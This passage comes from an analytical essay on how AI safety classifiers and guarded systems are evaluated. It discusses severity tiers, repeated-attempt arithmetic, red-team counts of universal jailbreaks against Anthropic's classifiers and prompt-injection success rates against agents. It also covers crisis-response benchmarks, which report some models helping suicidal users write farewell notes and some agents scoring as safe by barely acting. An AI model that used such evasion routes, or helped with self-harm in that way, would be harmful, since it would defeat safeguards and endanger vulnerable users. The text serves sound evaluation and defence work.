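| All harmful items together | 95 | 97 |
| Self-harm | 84 | 96 |
| Hate | 80 | 60 |
| Hate with threats | 75 | 65 |
| Sexual content | 70 | 94 |
| Violence | 52 | 56 |
| Graphic violence | 42 | 35 |
| Harassment | 38 | 73 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 27 | 49 |

Gemini's 73% miss rate on sexual content involving minors probably measures how often it failed to name that harm, not how often it let the content through. Its recall is below 95% on every label, which would be very unlikely if a flag for any harm counted as correct. A model that marks such an item only as "sexual" would get the label wrong but still flag the item. The mistake matters when the label determines what happens next, for instance if one label leads to a deleted post and another to a police report.

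Zhang and colleagues' main experiment divides content by the kind of evidence that makes it harmful. Each model applied one rule at a time, judging whether a text contains prominent offensive or sensitive language, whether its author intends or encourages harm, or whether it gives usable instructions. On a set of online comments, Gemini's recall was 91% for language, 25% for intent and 50% for instructions. Its accuracy on intent was still 92%, because few of the comments were harmful in that way.

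The reference labels are based on GPT-4.1's ratings, so some apparent misses may be labelling errors. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict on intent matched the labels 84% of the time. Even so, the drop from 91% to 25% is large, and it affects the messages that matter most in suicide prevention. A message such as "I won't need my things after Friday" contains no offensive words or instructions and is dangerous only because of the writer's intent.

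### Severity tiers in practice

Some developers already report results by severity, although usually for the language model and not for the classifiers around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sorts biology prompts into severe, dual-use (work with both legitimate and harmful applications) and benign tiers. It scores the severe and dual-use tiers by the share of responses that are safe, and the benign tier by the share that avoid needless refusals.

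| Tier | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Dual-use | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Benign | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.958 |

Averaging the tiers would hide a decline in the severe score, which fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even though the average of the three rows rose from 0.934 to 0.948. GPT-6 Astra then cut the rate of unsafe responses to severe prompts from 5.7% to 0.2%, but refused slightly more benign prompts. Astra's lowest score is 0.970, on dual-use prompts, so reporting only the worst row would omit the severe result. OpenAI's table has no confidence intervals or prompt counts, so readers can't tell whether 0.998 means one failure in 500 or ten in 5,000.

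A second set of results, which does have 95% intervals, gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted. The attacks are prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the training of earlier OpenAI models. No interval extends more than 5 percentage points from its figure.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
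| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

GPT-6 Sol responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts in the first test but 81.3% in the second. The weakest category is cybersecurity for Astra and Sol, and severe biology for Luna. Sol scored lower on severe biology than on high-risk biology, but the two intervals (77.0–84.9 and 81.8–88.9) overlap, so the order may be due to chance.

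OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the figures don't show how many dangerous answers would reach a user. But the layout would work just as well for a classifier, with one row for recall at each severity level and another for false alarms.

Outside testers use similar tiers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers. The top tier covers the narrow, highest-risk topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, the middle tier covers topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a good top-tier result at launch may not last.

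### The lowest of many noisy numbers

Statisticians can object that the lowest recall across categories is biased downward. Recall measured on a category with few examples varies by chance, so the lowest of many such figures is usually below that category's true recall.

Suppose a guard has a true recall of 90% in each of 20 slices, and the evaluator tests 50 dangerous items per slice. The guard misses an average of 5 items per slice, but often misses 3 or 7. The worst of the 20 slices typically has 9 misses, so the measured worst-slice recall will be about 82%, even though the true recall is 90% in every slice.

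The bias grows with the number of slices. With 50 items in each, the typical minimum is 86% for 5 slices, 82% for 20 and 78% for 100. A developer who tests more categories therefore gets a worse score for the same guard, and could raise the score by merging some of them. The test by Kang and colleagues has on the order of 100 items per rule, about half of them harmful, so ranking guards by their worst rule would have this problem.

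The bias can also make a useless fix look successful. If the developer retrains the guard after seeing the 82% and tests that slice again on new items, recall will probably rise to about 90% even if the retraining had no effect.

A confidence interval helps if it accounts for picking the slice after seeing the results. For a slice chosen in advance, 41 catches out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 69% to 90%. For the lowest of 20 slices, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of error by 20, which widens the interval to about 61% to 93%. The true value is well inside that range, but the range is too wide to help much in choosing between two guards.

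Larger slices help more. With 500 dangerous items in each of the 20 slices, the typical minimum is between 87% and 88%. That takes 10,000 labelled dangerous items, which is feasible for insults but much harder for rare, lethal harms. A method that needs fewer labelled items is to use the first test only to find suspicious slices and then collect new items for those.

Evaluators can also pool slices by moving each slice's figure towards the overall average, with smaller slices moving further. If they expect true recall to vary between slices with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a reading of 82% from 50 items becomes about 85%. This gives better estimates on average, but it assumes that the slices are similar. Pooling severe cases with mild ones would pull A's 40% towards its 95%, and the fewer severe cases the test contained, the better A would look. Evaluators should pool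 severe slices only with other severe slices, or report them unadjusted.

None of these corrections would make Classifier A acceptable. If its true recall on severe cases were 90%, the chance of it catching only 40 out of 100 would be practically zero, even for the lowest of 20 slices. The bias matters when the worst slice is only a few points below the rest, as in many comparisons between guards.

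## Testing the whole system instead of the classifier

Worst-category scores, like averages and weighted errors, come from running a classifier on a fixed set of messages. Some researchers and developers doubt that any such score can show that a service is safe. Attackers keep changing a request until one version gets through, so their messages aren't a random sample of dangerous requests. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it well. On this view, evaluators should test the classifier together with the language model, the reviewers, the account bans and the help offered to people in danger.

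### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a classifier misses a share m of dangerous requests and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If a classifier misses 1% of severe messages, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take a miss rate of about 0.05%. Classifier B misses 2% of severe messages, so its chance of letting at least one through is 87% over 100 attempts. Classifier A misses 60%, so its chance is already 84% after two attempts.

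The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If an attacker sends one message 100 times to a classifier that always gives it the same score, the overall chance of success stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each later attempt has 1.1 times the chance of the one before. The attacker's overall chance of getting through at least once then reaches about 63% after 25 attempts instead of 100.

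Bans reduce the attacker's chance of success. If the operator closes an account at its first flag, the chance per account is back to 1%, and the attacker needs 100 accounts to reach 63%. If only one flag in ten leads to a ban, the chance per account is at most about 9%, however long the attacker keeps trying. OpenAI doesn't promise a ban at the first flag. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one, after which the company can restrict, suspend or ban them.

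The risk also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. OpenAI's threat model for biology treats a single answer that slips past one layer as less worrying, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Assuming again that misses are independent, if a plan needs ten answers and the first flag ends it, even a classifier that misses half of the requests would let all ten through only about once in 1,000 tries. A universal jailbreak, which is a way of asking that works on most forbidden questions, breaks that assumption, because once it has worked for the first answer it will probably work for the other nine. This is why developers search for universal jailbreaks in particular.

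In suicide prevention, repetition usually helps the classifier, because someone in distress may write several worrying messages and one flag can be enough to start a review. Classifier A catches only 40% of severe messages, but if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five severe messages from the same person 92% of the time. In practice, A may miss every message from someone who hints at their plans in the same veiled way each time, and it has only one chance to catch someone who writes once.

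### How Anthropic counted serious failures

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of a guarded system against persistent attackers. It compares four versions of the classifiers that stop the company's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers first set the false-alarm rate. For the first two versions, they chose thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then paid outside testers to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model wrote a marking scheme for each question, and an answer counted as harmful if it got at least half the marks of an answer from a model with no safeguards. An attack that got harmful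 answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. A vague or wrong answer therefore didn't count as harmful, even if no classifier had flagged it.

The previous generation of classifiers checked questions and answers separately, while the exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question. In the two-stage version, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The final version uses a probe on Claude's internal activations as its first stage. The 95% intervals in this table assume that discoveries occur at random at a constant rate.

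| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half that of the previous generation, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 25% of the time. The same comparison for the final system gives about 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur only about 4% of the time if nothing had improved. The counts are fair evidence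 that the newer designs as a group are stronger, but not enough to rank them against each other.

Even that may be too generous, because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the bounties and the questions before testing the two-stage version. Many queries also come from the same people working on the same idea, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Testers found four attacks on the previous generation that answered all eight questions, one on the exchange classifier, and none on the last two systems. For the final system, finding none is only weak evidence of improvement. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 1.1 such attacks on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for the two-stage system, because at the same rate testers would have had only a 4% chance of finding none in 569,000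 queries. However, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. An interval describes what similar testers would find if they continued, so it doesn't cover better attackers.

Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long discoveries took, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal attacks on the previous generation, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated total of 1,736 hours of testing. That result is consistent with a true average of 310 hours of testing per discovery, or with a much longer average.

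Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation version in the table. The final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 24% for the original.

### Layers that a separate score misjudges

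In the final system, the first stage escalates about 5.5% of traffic, while the system as a whole refuses 0.05%. The first stage therefore flags about 110 exchanges for each one the system refuses, a false-alarm rate that would probably lead someone judging that stage alone to reject it. But a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time. A miss is more serious, because an exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second. The right threshold for the first stage thus depends on what comes after it.

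OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra has a similar structure. A fast first tier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model identifies which kind of threat, if any, an answer falls under and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI tests the two tiers together on difficult examples that experts have checked.

Separate scores also can't show whether two layers miss the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier catches 90%. If their misses are independent, 1% of requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% do. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers to make shared misses less likely. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and an external classifier than between those of two external classifiers, which helps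 explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

### Scores over n attempts

A score can also account for repeated attempts. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, attackers talk to the model, read its answers and adjust their approach. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would score 99% at n = 1 and 37% at n = 100. OpenAI runs this test without its production classifiers, so the result covers the model but not the whole system.

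A second test, by the security company Gray Swan, does include safeguards. It covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack success rate after 15 attempts isn't enough to predict the rate after 100. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, Astra's 8.5% would imply 0.6% per attempt and about 45% after 100. If the model always failed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would still be 8.5% after 100. Plotting the rate against the number of attempts helps to tell these cases apart, and the first is much worse for an operator facing patient attackers.

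### Whether warnings make agents safer

Detection can improve without the system becoming safer. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that receive a forecast of what their next action might lead to. In one setting, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In another, a guard checked each proposed action and sent risky ones back for revision. The researchers compared both with an agent that had no forecasts, using four language models on digital office and simulated household tasks.

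Optional forecasts had little effect. On the digital tasks, the score for following safety rules rose for two models and fell for two. The table shows the results for mandatory checks, with all scores out of 100. Safe success is the share of household runs in which the agent completed the task and the evaluators could confirm that it did so safely.

| Agent's model | Digital safety: no forecast | Digital safety: checked | Digital completion: no forecast | Digital completion: checked | Household safe success: no forecast | Household safe success: checked |
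|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

Mandatory checks made all four models safer on the digital tasks, but safe success on the household tasks fell for three of the four. The checks also increased the number of tokens processed about sixfold on the digital tasks and threefold on the household tasks.

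Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent can break few rules by doing very little, just as a classifier can avoid misses by flagging everything. More accurate forecasts didn't improve safety: when the researchers first ran each proposed action in a sandbox to show the agent its actual immediate consequence, the safety score was 84.7, slightly below the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. The sandbox checked only one step at a time, and violations still occurred later in the task.

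### After a correct flag

The same gap appears when chatbots talk to people in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply to each conversation should do. A panel of three language models, which the researchers had checked against clinicians, graded the replies.

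The models fully recognized the crisis in 36,337 graded conversations. In 35.3% of these, the reply lacked at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst. Rein and colleagues reviewed 200 of the incomplete cases and found that most still gave a route to human help in the final reply, but 18% did not, and 5.5% gave none anywhere in the conversation. As a share of all recognized crises, that is roughly 6% and 2%. Even 2% is a lot when the user may be about to die, and a detection score would count all of those conversations as successes.

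Models also did no better when the danger was more urgent. The average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. One company's service returned no answer in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations that showed a pattern of escalation, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted each missing answer as a pass.

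DistressBench has limits as a measure of care. Longer replies tend to score higher, partly because they have more chances to meet a criterion, and scores correlate only weakly with clinicians' overall judgment of a reply. Still, GeekWire reports that a benchmark from Mpathic, a startup that tests models for dangerous responses, also found that leading models often recognized distress but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate.

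In a larger evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older ones did. The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped write farewell notes, or stories whose details suggested they were about the user's own suicide. Part of the problem is detection. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting that" and still help with the task.

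Transluce also used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the consumer apps with the versions that developers use. Apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of each app's safeguards, which is a good argument for testing the finished product.

Testing the whole system includes testing what a company does with its own flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected the activity and suspended the account but did not call the police. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and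 says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the alleged figures are right, up to 377 flags would count as successes when recall is calculated, whatever the company did next.

Companies also dispute how much they must do once they have a warning. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn.

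The quality of the follow-up can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Suppose Classifier B flags 98 of the 100 severe messages, reviewers confirm 80% of those flags, and half of the confirmed cases get effective help. The service then helps about 39 people. A service using Classifier A, which flags 40 of the messages, would help 40 people if everyone it flagged got effective help. With equally good follow-up, B would help more than twice as many people as A. But a classifier's recall alone doesn't show how many people get help.

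### What classifier scores do better

Those who prefer classifier metrics can reply that system tests take a lot of compute and labor. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the compute used by the attacking models. Anthropic's 1,736 hours of human testing found a single high-risk vulnerability, which is a good result for the system but very little data. A team comparing ten thresholds can't repeat tests of this size for each one.

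System tests are also hard to repeat. Testers get better with practice, and developers fix the problems testers find, so the next test measures a different system. Transluce could not test older models such as GPT-4o in the consumer apps, where most people had used them, because the apps no longer offered them. A labelled test set stays the same, and developers can rerun it after every change.

A failed system test often doesn't show which part of the system failed. If an attacker gets a harmful answer, the cause could be the model's training, the first-stage threshold or the second classifier. Rein and colleagues tried to measure where in a conversation models went wrong, but withdrew the measure after clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed only slightly better than chance.

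Anthropic's own work supports this reply. Cunningham and colleagues chose the parts of the final system by testing classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many harmful exchanges each one missed. The best probe missed about 1.4%, close to the result for a classifier that uses much more compute, and combining the two did better than either alone. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries would not have let them make these comparisons.

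Fixed test sets go stale. OpenAI notes that its set of stored attacks makes older models look worse, because attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. A new model can do well on old attacks and still fail against new ones, which only fresh red-teaming would reveal. But fixed sets are much better than red-teaming at finding ordinary weaknesses. A red team that broke into a service running Classifier A might never learn that A catches only 40% of severe messages, while a few hundred labelled examples would make this obvious.

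## Where severity weights come from and whether they change the ranking

A labelled test set can reveal Classifier A's 60 severe misses only if someone has marked which messages are severe. To compare A with B by weighted error, someone also has to decide how many missed insults are as bad as one missed threat to life. Critics doubt that a death and an insult belong on one scale. A more practical question is whether the weights affect which classifier ranks higher.

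### How evaluators label severity

Yin and colleagues wrote a severity rubric for each of 11 harmful topics, including weapons, self-harm, hate and profanity. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. The level depends on seven features of the response, such as whether it discusses a harmful act, gives instructions or incites people to do it, and whether it would harm one person or a group. For privacy invasion, a level 1 response might describe past attacks. A level 2 response gives general instructions, a level 3 response gives detailed instructions for getting someone's personal information, and a level 4 response gives workable steps that could affect public order.

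The rubrics rank responses within a topic, which is easier than ranking them across topics. A level 4 response about profanity is probably much less dangerous than a level 4 response about weapons, but both have the same number.

The six existing moderation models that Yin and colleagues compared with their own caught between 6.5% and 21.1% of level 1 responses, which are the lowest-risk. They caught between 39.7% and 69.9% at level 2 and between 65.6% and 94.3% at levels 3 and 4. Many of the level 1 misses may reflect differences in policy, since other developers might well consider a factual discussion of privacy attacks safe. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to flag level 1 responses, it did better on their own test but worse on other people's tests, so they left those responses out of the final training data for that task.

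People often disagree about the level. Six annotators labelled a sample of 200 responses, with at least three annotators per response. Their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 on a measure that counts disagreements between adjacent levels as smaller, so many of the disagreements were probably of that kind. General-purpose models were not a good substitute for annotators. GPT-4o, given five examples, averaged an F1 of 54.3 out of 100 across the levels, compared with 78.4 for Yin and colleagues' trained model.

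*First, do NOHARM* tests the advice that AI systems give doctors, using harm definitions from the World Health Organization's existing classification for patient safety. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean that taking the action could cause severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm. Ratings of 4 to 6 are uncertain, and no rating is reserved for death.

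The physicians' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is weak evidence that they agreed on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm.

#### When raters disagree

NOHARM counts an action as severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise moves it down a tier. It treats severe ratings as noisy, and the rule is meant to keep a few of them from dominating the results. An evaluator who worries more about overlooking a fatal case might instead use the most severe label whenever raters disagree.

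Suppose three people label the 10,000 harmful messages in the invented service. Each independently recognizes 80% of the severe messages and wrongly marks 5% of the mild ones as severe.

| Who must call a message severe | Mild messages labelled severe | Severe messages labelled severe | A's recall on the "severe" set | B's recall on the "severe" set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one rater (the graver label) | 1,412 | 99 | 91% | 81% |
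| At least two raters | 72 | 90 | 64% | 90% |
| All three raters | 1 | 51 | 41% | 98% |

Taking the more severe label keeps nearly every severe message, but mild messages far outnumber them, which makes A appear better than B at catching severe cases. Requiring all three raters to agree gives almost the right recall for both classifiers but loses half of the severe messages. The lost half would probably include veiled messages such as "I won't need my things after Friday," on which raters are most likely to disagree and classifiers are most likely to fail.

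Using the graver label is still sensible when deciding what to do with a single live message, because the worst result of a mistake is an unnecessary review. A majority vote works better in this example for measuring recall on a rare tier, and experts could then recheck the messages on which raters disagreed.

### From levels to weights

Severity levels only rank responses from less to more severe. Using the level numbers as weights would treat a level 4 response as exactly four times as bad as a level 1 response, a ratio that Yin and colleagues' rubrics don't establish. Researchers who want a single score have to choose the weights separately.

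Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight language models for bias in nine applications, from medical decisions to news summaries. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, introduced VoxParity, a test of AI agents that handle phone calls. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes, and so does the right action. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background.

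| Benchmark | What it scores | Weights | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALF | Fairness of language models | Mild 1, moderate 2, severe 3 | By judgment |
| NOHARM | Medical advice | Mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 | By searching for weights that gave stable rankings |
| VoxParity | Actions of voice agents | Service friction 1, privacy or compliance 2, duty to vulnerable customers 4, financial loss 5, life safety 10 | By judgment |

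Mekky and colleagues sorted the applications by whether the harm is reversible, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it happens. These criteria explain why medicine ranks above news summaries, but not why the ratio of their weights is 3 rather than 30. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgments and that a hospital, a school and a regulator might reasonably choose different ones. Mangla set each scenario's tier from the protective action, the sector and the rule behind it, and set 18 by hand, recording a reason for each.

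None of the three benchmarks scores a safety classifier, and their weights apply to different things. HALF weights the application, so a trivial bias in a medical answer counts three times as much as a serious one in a news summary. NOHARM weights each piece of advice, but a doctor may notice missing advice before the patient is harmed, whereas there may be no one to catch a message about suicide that a classifier misses.

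#### Whether stable rankings justify a weight

NOHARM tested many combinations of weights and compared each one's ranking of AI systems with the rankings from slightly different weights. It measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It then chose the lowest weights with a tau of 0.95, at which about one pair of systems in 40 changes places.

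This is a good reason to think that small changes to the weights would not affect NOHARM's ranking much, but it doesn't support the claim that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. In the invented example, changing the weight of a severe miss from 5 to 6 leaves A ahead, and changing it from 100 to 101 leaves B ahead, so two weights can produce opposite rankings even though each ranking is stable under small changes.

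Choosing weights that keep the ranking stable also tends to favour large weights. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 doubles the influence of severe errors, whereas raising it from 24 to 25 increases their influence by only about 4%. As the weight grows, the score depends increasingly on severe errors alone, so the ranking stops changing even if the weight is unreasonable. Taking the lowest weights that pass the test limits this problem, but the result still depends on the choice of 0.95 as the cutoff.

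The ratio of the highest weight to the lowest is 3 in HALF, 10 in VoxParity and 24 in NOHARM. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* gives a collision a weight of 25 and a detour a weight of 1, as a matter of "reasonable engineering judgement." All four ratios are below 25.6, the break-even weight for A and B, so an evaluator who borrowed any of them would choose A, which misses 60 potentially fatal messages. The researchers chose these weights for other kinds of error, so this doesn't count in A's favour, but it is a good reason not to borrow weights from another field.

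### What happened when researchers changed the weights

Severity weights change the ranking in HALF only slightly, although Mekky and colleagues report a substantial change. Moving from a plain average of all 12 data sets to the weighted average swaps only two neighbouring pairs of models, and one of those pairs was almost tied. Half of the data sets are in the severe tier, so the weights raise that tier's share of the score only from 50% to 67%. Mekky and colleagues rank GPT-4.1 second without weights and fifth with them, but the scores they list as unweighted match, for all eight models, the scores on a single data set, a test of stereotypes called BBQ. A plain average of all 12 data sets also puts GPT-4.1 fifth.

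In Mangla's tests, changing the severity weights from 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking of the systems unchanged. The weights for different kinds of error mattered much more. VoxParity assigns a penalty of 1 for carrying out a routine request when the sound called for protection, 0.5 for doing nothing or taking the wrong protective step, and 0.1 for asking a question or handing the call to someone else. Mangla then multiplies the penalty by the severity weight. Raising the penalty for asking or handing over to 0.5 changed the order in the middle of the ranking.

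Under the original penalties, the model Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni ranked among the three safest systems, although it took the right action only 9% of the time. It mostly asked for clarification, which in a life-safety call incurs the same penalty as carrying out the wrong request in a call where only service quality is at stake. An operator whose safety classifier can defer cases to a reviewer faces the same problem, and should probably decide how heavily to penalize slow or unnecessary deferrals before debating severity tiers.

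#### Medical images

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied scores that estimate whether an AI model has answered a question about a medical image correctly. A hospital could accept answers with high scores and have staff review the rest. The researchers sorted the questions into three tiers of harm and calculated how much of the workload the hospital could accept while keeping the error rate at or below 20%. They did this with equal weights, then with weights of 1, 2 and 4, and then with 1, 3 and 9, applying the weights to both the workload and the errors.

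Changing the severity weights hardly affected the ranking of the scoring methods, with only one neighbouring pair swapping places on one data set. It had a larger effect on the share of the workload that the best method could accept. On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, that share fell from 34.6% with equal weights to 19.9% with the steepest ones. On GMAI-MMBench, a larger and more varied set, it rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

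Severity weighting moved scores on the two data sets in opposite directions because the models did better on low-harm questions in SLAKE (79% correct, compared with 43% for high-harm questions) and on high-harm questions in GMAI-MMBench (50%, compared with 38% for low-harm questions). Severity weights can therefore affect whether any system is good enough to use, even when they don't affect which one is best.

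These figures assume the best possible threshold, chosen after seeing the correct answers. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician checked them. The difference between the data sets is still informative, because it follows directly from the models' accuracy in each tier.

#### Building rules and robots

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as the required width of an escape stair. Each of the 150 test questions has a weight from 1 to 3, based on the safety consequences of a wrong answer. Weighting raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point, and 87 of the 95 confidence intervals for the change included zero.

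Severity weighting had little room to raise the error rate in this test. The weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57 per question, so most questions were at or near the maximum of 3. Even if every error had fallen on questions with a weight of 3, the weighted error rate on the full set could have been at most 1.166 times the unweighted rate. The weights were also unreliable, since a second, blind rating matched the original for only 91 of the 150 questions (kappa 0.226). A small effect in this test is therefore weak evidence that severity doesn't matter elsewhere.

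The robot study used severity weights in training. Its logistic regression model caught 85.1% of high-severity events with ordinary training, 98.5% with fixed weights and 99.8% with adaptive weights. The adaptive weights also increased with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and its sensors' uncertainty. But the false-alarm rate rose from 14.3% to 33.3% and then to 49.9%. When the researcher compared methods at the same false-alarm rate, the adaptive advantage shrank to 98.6% against 98.4%. Most of the gain came from flagging more often, which an operator can also do by lowering the threshold.

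The main simulation also had no collisions, so the weight of 25 never applied. The researcher added a smaller simulation in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. Adaptive weights raised recall on collisions from 85.0% to 98.4%, but with a false-alarm rate of 79.9%. With ordinary training, the four models ranked in the same order in the main simulation by F1 as by severity-weighted recall.

### When weights must matter

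The studies that varied the weights mostly compared systems with similar strengths and weaknesses. Positive weights can reverse a ranking only if one classifier is better on mild cases and the other is better on severe ones. Classifier A has higher recall than B on mild cases but lower recall on severe ones, so they change places at a weight of 25.6.

The results from Yin and colleagues are close to that second case. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each rank all seven models in the same order, so changing the weights among those levels can't affect the ranking. Only level 1 ranks them differently, and GPT-4o's small overall lead over ShieldGemma comes entirely from that level, where GPT-4o catches 21.1% of responses and ShieldGemma catches 14.7%. With equal numbers of responses at each level, weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be enough to put ShieldGemma ahead, though the gap could still be noise.

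This agreement between severity levels may partly reflect where developers set their thresholds, because Yin and colleagues did not equalize false-alarm rates for this comparison. Rankings on ordinary recall can flip when evaluators set all the classifiers to the same low false-alarm rate, and rankings by severity level might too.

The share of severe cases in the test also affects the ranking. If half of the harmful messages in a test were severe, instead of one in 100, the break-even weight for A and B would fall from 25.6 to about 0.26, and B would win with equal weights. Severe messages would then count 99 times as much, relative to mild ones, as they do in the service's real traffic. An evaluator who fills a test set with severe cases is therefore already weighting them more heavily, even if the score counts every miss equally. This is one reason explicit weights had so little effect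 in HALF and the building-rules study, where severe items were common.

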